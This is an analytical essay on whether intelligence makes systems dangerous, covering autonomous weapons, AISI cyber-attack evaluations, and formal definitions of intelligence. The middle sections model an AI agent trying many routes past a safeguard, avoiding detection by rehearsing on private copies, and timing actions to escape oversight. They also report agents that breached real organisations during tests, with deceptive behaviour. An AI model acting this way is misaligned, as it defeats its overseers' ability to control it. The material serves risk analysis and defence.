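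A human crew approved this launch. They had about a minute to decide, and the inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. The battery was also short of communications equipment, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

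On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The computer displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crews to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

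The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in a report released in 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles but traced the friendly-fire deaths to several weaknesses. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked badly, and Patriot units did not receive enough information from other sensors. The board also criticised an operating procedure that was largely automatic and relied on crews to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

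These weaknesses were more dangerous because the Patriot units encountered so many friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 units, and the board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million opportunities and the system made a fatal error in one of every million, the expected number of fatal errors would be three. Iraq fired only a small number of ballistic missiles, so friends far outnumbered enemies, as on the road in the invented example.

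### Would better machines save civilians?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually treat civilians better than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain who is in front of it. It doesn't act out of fear, anger or revenge, and it can combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin supports this with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

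He also points out that frightened people tend to ignore information that contradicts their expectations. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. The Tornado crew, by contrast, died because a machine misclassified their aircraft and the machine's operators believed the result. Together, the two cases give no general reason to trust either the human or the computer.

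Arkin does not expect robots to be perfect, and he has favoured a moratorium on such weapons until they can outperform human soldiers in this respect. That standard is reasonable for the moment of attack, but somebody would have to test the weapons against it in conditions where people are wounded, surrendering or pretending to be civilians. The unsupported claims about the POM-3 are a reason for someone other than the manufacturer to run these tests.

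The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that autonomous weapons would let a small group kill a very large number of people. In a 2015 comment in *Nature* he expected that armies could eventually deploy small armed machines by the million, and he develops the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Killing that many people with rifles takes a large number of soldiers, along with officers, food and transport, and some of the soldiers may refuse. A remotely piloted drone still needs a pilot. If each drone finds and attacks its own target, a small group can launch as many drones as it can buy. Russell therefore regards cheap autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave buildings standing, and the attacker could choose the number of victims or select them by appearance.

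The drones in this scenario need only fairly limited intelligence. Each has to fly without crashing and recognise a human being, but it doesn't have to plan a campaign or understand why anyone is fighting. The attack can be so large because no one has to supervise each drone. The Morris worm similarly spread to thousands of computers without further work by its author, but drones cannot copy themselves, so somebody has to manufacture a million of them and transport them to the target.

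In response to a short film that Russell had helped make, Scharre argued in 2017 that governments were unlikely to let terrorists obtain such weapons in bulk and that defenders would find countermeasures. Russell and three co-authors replied that mass production was quite feasible and that defences against swarms of small drones were far from adequate. Neither side could point to a past attack that settled the question. As of November 2026, campaigners said that drones striking on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is also often hard to tell from public information how much a human was involved in a particular strike.

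Arkin and Russell could both be right. Robots may kill fewer civilians per attack than soldiers would, but more in total because there are many more attacks. Arkin is mostly concerned with *f* in the calculation, and Russell with *n*.

### Autonomy in the definitions

The two most influential definitions of an autonomous weapon are almost identical. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines it as a weapon that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after its activation. It strikes when a sensor reading matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as a weapon that "once activated, can select and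 engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The US definition includes weapons whose operators can step in and stop them.

The ICRC and the Pentagon's directive treat mines differently. The ICRC counts them as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, since a signal from the surroundings sets them off and the user does not know in advance whom they will strike. The directive excludes mines. We can't infer from this whether the Pentagon thinks a contact mine "selects" its victim, because the directive also excludes weapons that clearly don't select anything, such as unguided munitions. Under this exclusion, a mine and a drone could both strike without human approval and still come under different American rules.

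Neither definition depends on intelligence. The ICRC says an autonomous weapon "may, but need not, rely on artificial intelligence". Under the directive, a sophisticated missile that recognises and follows the tank its operator chose is only semi-autonomous, while a much cruder weapon that attacks anything that emits a certain radar signal is autonomous. Software that uses AI to recommend targets to a human commander falls outside the ICRC's definition, even if it proposes targets faster than anyone can examine them properly.

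The directive does not ban weapons that fire without human approval, though it is often thought to. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Defensive systems supervised by an operator do not need this approval if they protect bases or vehicles from fast or massed attacks and target equipment rather than people. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask for further instructions, a requirement that a contact mine could never meet.

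American policy may soon change. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an updated directive in June 2026 to reflect the progress of AI. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance the Pentagon approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, whereas a human starts the action now. An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that a human always takes part in critical decisions.

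### The talks in Geneva

The ICRC's legal argument for new rules starts from the requirement under the laws of war that people judge whether an attack is lawful. Nobody makes a further judgement after a person activates the weapon, so the commander must be confident in advance that every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it remains active. This is feasible for a warship or a military radar, which will still be a military target an hour later. It is much harder for a house, which stops being a military target when the fighters leave it, or for a soldier, who may surrender while the weapon is on its way.

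For this reason, the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed to target people. It also wants them to prohibit any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, which could include weapons that keep learning after activation. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, duration and area, and a requirement that a human be able to intervene in time.

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair (UN, 2026). The experts left open whether the instrument would be legally binding (News, *Why is the world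 struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026).

At the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, but the proposal failed. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

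Early on 21 November the parties settled on a compromise that gives the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

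Those states could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did in the 1990s when its protocol on mines fell short of a ban. Those negotiations produced the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia and the United States have not joined. If the same two countries stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the states most interested in building them.

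## What danger can intelligence add?

People can plan around a mine or a Patriot battery because someone fixed in advance how it would react. It is harder to plan around a system that finds its own means to an end. The argument that intelligence causes danger rests on five abilities that a contact mine lacks: searching among many means, responding to countermeasures, applying skills in new settings, acquiring further means, and anticipating correction.

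### A hundred routes instead of one

A mine has one way of hurting someone. If the charge is damp and fails to explode, the mine does not try anything else. Now suppose that an AI agent is working on a task for a company, and a safeguard stands between the agent and a payment system that it has no permission to use. Each route past the safeguard has a 1% chance of success, and the routes are independent, so the failure of one has no bearing on the next. Write *p* for the chance that a single route works and *N* for the number of different routes the agent tries. The chance that at least one of them works is

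*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts to get round it, a system limited to one fixed attempt has a 1% chance of success. A system that can think of 100 different ways round it has about a 63% chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the attempts are independent. With 300 ways, the chance is about 95%.

The routes have to differ enough that one defense can't block them all. A program with no intelligence can guess thousands of passwords from a list, but an administrator can stop it by locking the account after ten wrong guesses. An intelligent system can find different kinds of routes, which raises *N*, and pick out the promising ones, which raises *p*.

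In practice, routes are rarely independent. Suppose half of all companies maintain their systems so well that no route works, while at the other half each route has a 2% chance of working. The average is still 1% per route. But at a company chosen at random, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is now ½ × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%.

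Detection makes an even bigger difference. Go back to the independent routes, and suppose that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting somebody who shuts the agent down. Then the chance that it ever succeeds, however many routes it knows, is

0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The denominator is the chance that any given attempt ends the contest, either because the agent succeeds or because the defenders notice its failure. Noticing one failure in twenty is enough to cut the agent's chance of eventually succeeding from near certainty to 17%. This protection is weaker if the agent can fail where nobody is watching, for instance by trying its plan on a private copy of the software. The defenders then see only the few attempts that the agent has reason to think will work.

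Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes something like this search in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He thinks that weaknesses organisations have tolerated for years can now be found and exploited "at a scale that was once unimaginable". He does not think that AI has invented new ways to attack.

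### Countermeasures, new settings and further means

If deminers clear 90% of the mines in a field, they remove about 90% of the danger. If defenders close 90% of the agent's 300 routes, it still has 30, and its chance of success falls from 95% to 26%, a reduction of only about 73%. The 26% figure holds only if the agent finds no new routes. Unlike the Morris worm, an agent that works out why an attempt failed may think of routes outside the original 300.

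A mine under a footpath is no danger to people who travel by river. The working definition of intelligence requires effectiveness across varied situations, so an intelligent system may be able to do harm in places its designers never considered. For example, a general-purpose language model that a company bought to draft letters may also be good at finding faults in software. In risk terms, this transfer widens exposure. Searching and responding make people more vulnerable, because their precautions fail more often.

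A mine can explode only once, but an agent can use what it gains to gain more. One password may let it read messages that contain another, and it can use money to buy computing time or pay people to run errands. Each gain can open new routes, so the number of routes, *N*, grows. This raises the question of whether the danger comes from the agent's intelligence or from the power it collects, which needs separate treatment.

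Lastly, intelligence could help a system weaken human oversight, which limits nearly every other hazard in the long run. An agent that can predict when its operators will step in could finish before they look, or hide what it is doing. A mine cannot predict that a deminer is coming. Some mines have devices that set them off when somebody lifts them, but only because an engineer anticipated the deminer. Whether an agent would use its foresight to avoid correction or to ask permission first depends on its goals.

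### Pathogens adapt without intelligence

Bacteria and viruses do a good deal of this without any intelligence. They copy themselves in enormous numbers, with random errors. When a drug kills most of the copies, the few that happen to resist it survive and multiply. In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that the errors that make bacteria resistant arise by chance, not in response to the threat. They grew many small, separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus that kills them. Most cultures had few or no survivors, but a handful had very many, because a resistant mutant had appeared in them long before the virus was added and had left many descendants. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors.

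Drug resistance in bacteria evolves without intelligence, and it kills far more people than mines do. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet* in 2022 that drug-resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Through natural selection, bacteria evolve many different ways to survive countermeasures, and they also pick up resistance genes from other species. So adaptation can produce some of the abilities that arguments for AI risk attribute to intelligence.

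The treatment of HIV shows where selection falls short. An untreated patient produces roughly ten billion new virus particles a day, and the virus makes about one copying error for every 30,000 letters of its genetic code. On any day, then, some 300,000 particles carry an error at any given letter. If one such error is enough to defeat a drug, resistant particles almost certainly exist before the patient takes the first pill. But suppose that doctors give three drugs together and that each takes a different error to defeat. The expected number of particles with all three errors is

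10^10 ÷ 30,000^3 ≈ 0.0004 a day

or about one in seven years. The estimate is crude, but it helps to explain why combinations of three drugs succeeded in the 1990s where single drugs had failed. A particle that can defeat only one of the three gains almost nothing while the patient takes all of them, so the virus can't easily build up resistance one step at a time. A planner can take a step that brings no benefit until two others are in place.

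Natural selection also has no goal. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had largely taken over, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and spread it. This change worked against the scientists' aim of killing rabbits. An intelligent system can keep the same goal while changing its methods, and it can reject a bad plan without first losing many copies of itself.

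### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how far models can get through a long plan in a hostile setting. Its test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

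Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records one complete attack in ten attempts.

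| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By the time of the Kimi test, the most capable American models reached an average of 28.5 steps, and the best of them completed the attack in seven out of ten attempts.

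These results allow a nearly fair comparison, which the mine and the Go program did not, because the network, the task and the budget stay the same while the model changes. The more capable models do more damage, though this may be partly because some models had more training in computer security. The same model also gets further when it can use more tokens, so part of the success comes from persistence.

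Small improvements at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long plan. If all 32 steps of the attack were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each with probability *q* would complete the attack with probability *q*^32. Completing the attack three times in ten would require a *q* of about 96.3%, and six times in ten about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the chance of finishing. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model that recovers from its mistakes can do better than this formula allows, but small gains still compound in any plan that requires many successes in a row.

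AISI told the models to attack, so the test measured what they can do when directed, but not their propensity, which is what they tend to do when nobody forces the choice. The test network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

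### A harder network, and some real ones

AISI has since built a network with stronger protections and no deliberate way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models, which had no list of methods to work through, formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is much closer to searching and responding than anything the Morris worm did.

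The newer model's median successful run also took less time and money, at 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, an attacker who could use the models without restrictions could cheaply try again elsewhere.

But the result has limits, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than the researchers had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks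 on their own.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, reports a similar improvement on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level of difficulty.

In 2026 some agents under test also reached real systems outside the test. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC, spoke of "unsanctioned actions" and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet". He warned that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

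A sealed test is supposed to make an AI agent safe, as a locked bunker does a mine, but in these cases the seal failed. Human error contributed to at least some of the failures, so they don't isolate the effect of intelligence. Still, a mine stays put when someone leaves the bunker open, and a less capable agent would probably have done less with the same opening.

### How large is the advantage?

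Grace accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power and resources, but she sees little reason to think that it must outweigh everything else that helps, such as money, allies, social standing or a reputation for being trustworthy. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of taking over. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not especially powerful.

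Someone might answer that humans are too alike in ability for such comparisons to mean much, and that a superintelligence would stand much further above us. Grace doubts this. In chess, she estimates, the best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, and the gap between amateur play and random moves may be no larger than that. A lead of *D* points gives an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

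so a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91%, and one who is 2,000 points ahead should practically never lose. Differences among humans can be enormous when the contest depends on a single skill.

But both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who has to play without a queen can lose to a good club player, and Grace argues that an AI system might start with several handicaps of that size. It may own nothing, have no vote, and be distrusted by the people whose help it needs. How far skill can make up for such handicaps depends on the contest. Greater skill gave an overwhelming advantage in AISI's harder network, where the older model failed every time and the newer ones succeeded every time, but it may not do so in winning an election or running a farm.

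Grace's evidence counts against the claim that a more intelligent system must prevail, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence contributes to danger, because it still shows a small effect, an extra $6,000 a year in income. The income figures also describe people who can't copy themselves, mostly obey the law, and mostly aren't trying to gain power over anyone.

### Humans and other species

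Introductions to AI risk often appeal to human history. Humans are weaker than lions and slower than horses, yet the survival of both now depends largely on human decisions. If intelligence explains this, a machine more intelligent than humans could come to decide what happens to humans.

The effect of human intelligence is hard to isolate because humans differ from other animals in several ways at once. They have language and capable hands, they cooperate with strangers, and they pass on what they learn. There is only one such species to study, so nobody can vary its intelligence while holding the rest fixed. Organisms have also transformed the planet at the expense of other species without being intelligent. The spread of land plants, which changed soils, rivers and the atmosphere, is a leading proposed cause of a mass extinction in the Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago.

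Grace argues that individual intelligence is the wrong explanation for human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge and tools that millions of people built up over generations, and from banks, telephones and other means of working together. Without these, a machine that only matched one human in intelligence would be in Alice's position.

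The same reasoning applies to a machine somewhat above human level. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system slightly cleverer than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one research project, but Grace sees no reason why it should outdo a whole society.

The weak point of this reply is that an AI system need not start like Alice. Developers train language models on much of what people have written, and Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at extracting information from it and at coordinating with one another. Copies of one model can also work in parallel, so the total amount of thinking matters at least as much as how clever any one copy is.

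AI systems do not automatically get Bob's place in society, which lets him sign a contract, hold a bank account and keep his wages. If they can't do these things, most of the proceeds of their work go to their owners. Grace concludes that systems of roughly human ability would not gain power as easily as many people imagine. That conclusion holds only while people keep these privileges to themselves, but companies have a commercial reason to let agents spend money and sign for deliveries.

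### What thinking cannot speed up

Greater intelligence would add little to some tasks. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they will ever be. Even a much better forecaster could not predict the weather much further ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow so quickly.

Many projects also involve waiting. Suppose that a new medicine takes ten years to develop, of which four go on thinking and six on trials, factories and permissions. If a fraction *s* of the total time *T* is thinking, and a machine thinks *k* times as fast as the people it replaces, the project takes

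*T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

With *s* = 0.4 and *k* = 100, the ten years shrink to 6.04 years. Making the machine a million times as fast would save only another two weeks. A harmful plan that depended on building factories, growing things or winning people's trust would face the same kind of limit, and the delay would give other people time to notice.

How reassuring this is depends on the plan. An attack on a computer network consists almost entirely of thinking and typing, and the models in AISI's harder test took hours to do work that might take people much longer. Some of the six years in the example are there to protect patients, and a system that ignored patient safety could skip them. A machine could also run many experiments at once, and pay or persuade people to do the physical work. But that work would still require materials and time, so the more physical work a catastrophe requires,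 the less one can infer about the danger from intelligence alone.

### The same skill in defence

An AI model that is good at finding weaknesses is also useful to people who want to repair them. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in a test version of its own research platform, and its staff found and fixed several real problems.

In the invented example, defenders who used a model to find and close 290 of the 300 routes would cut the agent's chance of success from 95% to just under 10%. Defenders have some advantages, since they know their own systems and can search them before anyone attacks. When the maker of a program repairs a fault, everyone who installs the repair benefits. But the attacker needs only one route that the defenders missed, and a repair doesn't protect systems where it hasn't been installed. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advises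 repairing known weaknesses within hours rather than days.

Defenders also have a head start if the most capable models reach them first. Developers can monitor users of a closed model and cut them off, but they lose that control with an open-weight model because anyone can download it and remove the safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh expects open models with skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027.

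## Is intelligence defined well enough to carry the argument?

AISI compared models without defining intelligence, by counting the steps of an attack that each one finished. The argument for AI risk is about systems far more intelligent than any human, which nobody has built. Critics object that "far more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning, and several researchers have tried to define it.

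A contact mine and an imaginary planner help show what their definitions measure. The planner can work out an excellent plan for almost any goal but has no screen, motor or network connection through which to act. In the working sense of intelligence, the ability to find effective means to an end, the mine has none and the planner has a great deal.

### A sum over all possible environments

The most ambitious definition comes from two AI researchers. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

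Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

The agent, π, is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action, possibly with some randomness. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in binary digits (bits) of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

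Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is best. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58.

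*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor, and the weighting is a problem for an argument about danger. Describing a company's network realistically would take a very long program, so breaking into that network would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because chess is only one environment and the machine is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter show that a crude learner would score higher. This learner keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, nine times in ten takes the action that looks best, and otherwise acts at random. AlphaGo would presumably score no higher than Deep Blue.

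Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because *K* is not computable. Finding the shortest description of an environment would require trying all the shorter programs, but some of these never stop running, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing an agent on a large sample of random environments, using a measure of complexity that also accounts for running time.

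### The choice of reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. The machine works like a programming language, and an environment that takes a short program in one language may take a long one in another. For any two machines, the difference is at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one imitate the other. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long text. But in the formula for Υ the complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

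Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how badly the choice of reference machine can distort intelligence scores. In one of their constructions, an agent gets the maximum reward for ever if its first action is, say, to wait, and nothing for ever if it does anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that begins by waiting scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001. A contact mine begins by waiting, so with this reference machine it ranks among the most intelligent possible agents.

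Any agent that a computer could run, even one that never does anything, can score as close to the maximum as one likes with a suitable choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

No one would choose such a machine in good faith, and Leike and Hutter call the machines in their main proofs unnatural. But nobody has found a principle for identifying the natural ones. Legg and Hutter had already admitted that rankings can change with the reference machine, though they expected, perhaps rightly, little change among highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. The mine would presumably score very low on a simple reference machine, but above zero, because some environments reward an agent whatever it does.

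The planner's outputs are always blank, so under the formula it follows the same rule as a stone and gets the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this result. They write that if an agent never uses its intelligence to affect its environment, that intelligence is "of no practical consequence". Giving the planner a screen could raise its score sharply without changing its reasoning.

A low score doesn't show that a system is safe either. Leike and Hutter point out that replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns the best possible agent into the worst, so a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one. A machine that worked skilfully against everything its designers rewarded would score lower than an object that did nothing.

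### Hitting a small target

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a different quantity. Rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then count the ones at least as good as what actually happened. If there are *N* equally likely outcomes and *n* of them are at least that good, the agent's optimisation power is

log₂(*N*/*n*) bits

Suppose a passenger wants to reach one house in a town of 1,024. A taxi that takes her to the door has achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes, which counts as 10 bits. If it only gets her to the right street, which has 32 houses, that counts as log₂(1,024/32), or 5 bits.

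The figure depends on which outcomes one counts. If the taxi was already in the right street, finding the house scores only 5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, therefore assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. This distribution is easy enough to estimate for a taxi, but much harder for an AI agent that has worked inside a company for a year.

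Yudkowsky calls intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization", which depends on the resources used and the range of problems as well as the number of bits. The post has no formula for resources or range. One reader immediately asked what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals.

A mine has no preferences by which to rank outcomes. One could invent a ranking with "somebody steps on the mine and dies" at the top, but one could do the same for a falling rock. Yudkowsky discusses a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin wants to land heads predicts nothing beyond "it always lands heads". Likewise, "it explodes under pressure" predicts what the mine will do without any mention of wanting. The soldier who chose to lay it on a busy path does have preferences, and any optimisation power in that choice is his.

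The planner leaves the outcome to chance. This scores about 1.4 bits on average, because a random outcome falls in the best half of the ranking half the time, in the best quarter a quarter of the time, and so on.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence less formally, as prediction and steering. Prediction means working out what one will observe before observing it, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. This account describes the planner better than the formulas do, since the planner predicts extremely well but does no steering. But it provides no unit for measuring how much more intelligent one system is than another.

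### Skill and the speed of learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that high skill and high intelligence are different things. A programmer can give a machine a skill by writing it in, or by letting the machine practise for an enormous time. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

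Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the test departs from what the system could have learned from practice. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the new, relevant information it received during practice. The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over a stated range of tasks. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and doesn't claim that it is the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency but accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence.

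A mine never learns, so it scores zero. A finished Go program that no longer learns is, in Chollet's terms, a "skill program", the product of an intelligent process rather than an intelligent system. The planner scores zero until somebody runs a program it has devised.

For many dangers, however, skill matters more than efficiency. Suppose two AI agents are equally good at breaking into networks, but one needed ten times as much practice and prior knowledge as the other. Under Chollet's formula, the slower learner is a tenth as intelligent at this task, but both are equally dangerous to a company they attack today. The faster learner would be more dangerous after the company changed its defences.

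| Definition | Contact mine | Planner with no outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's Υ | Very low, or nearly maximal on a rigged reference machine | The same as a stone |
| Optimisation power | Undefined, for want of preferences | Whatever luck brings |
| Chollet's efficiency | Zero | Zero until somebody runs its programs |
| Prediction and steering | Neither | Excellent prediction, no steering |

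None of these definitions includes harm. A system that clears mines and one that lays them could score the same on all four.

### Is there anything there to measure?

Keith Adams, an engineer who was at Facebook's AI research laboratory when it started in 2013, thinks the whole effort is misguided. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), an essay on an investment firm's website, he argues that no established concept of intelligence lets anyone prove theorems about it, calculate limits on what it can do or test whether a system has it. This goes too far, since Leike and Hutter's results are theorems about a precisely defined quantity. But nobody can calculate that quantity, and the results show that the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice, so they do little to help somebody who wants to know how intelligent a particular machine is.

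Adams prefers to argue from computational hardness. For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, nobody knows a method that works efficiently in every case, and most experts believe none exists. If they are right, greater intelligence would not produce one. Cryptographers already build codes that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem, and Adams suggests constraining AI with similar problems.

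Computational hardness limits what thinking can achieve, but it usually concerns exact solutions to the worst cases. A delivery firm can manage with a route that is nearly the shortest. An attacker can also avoid the hard problem, for example by finding a password in someone's email instead of breaking the code. Adams concedes that he has no complete translation from cryptography to AI safety.

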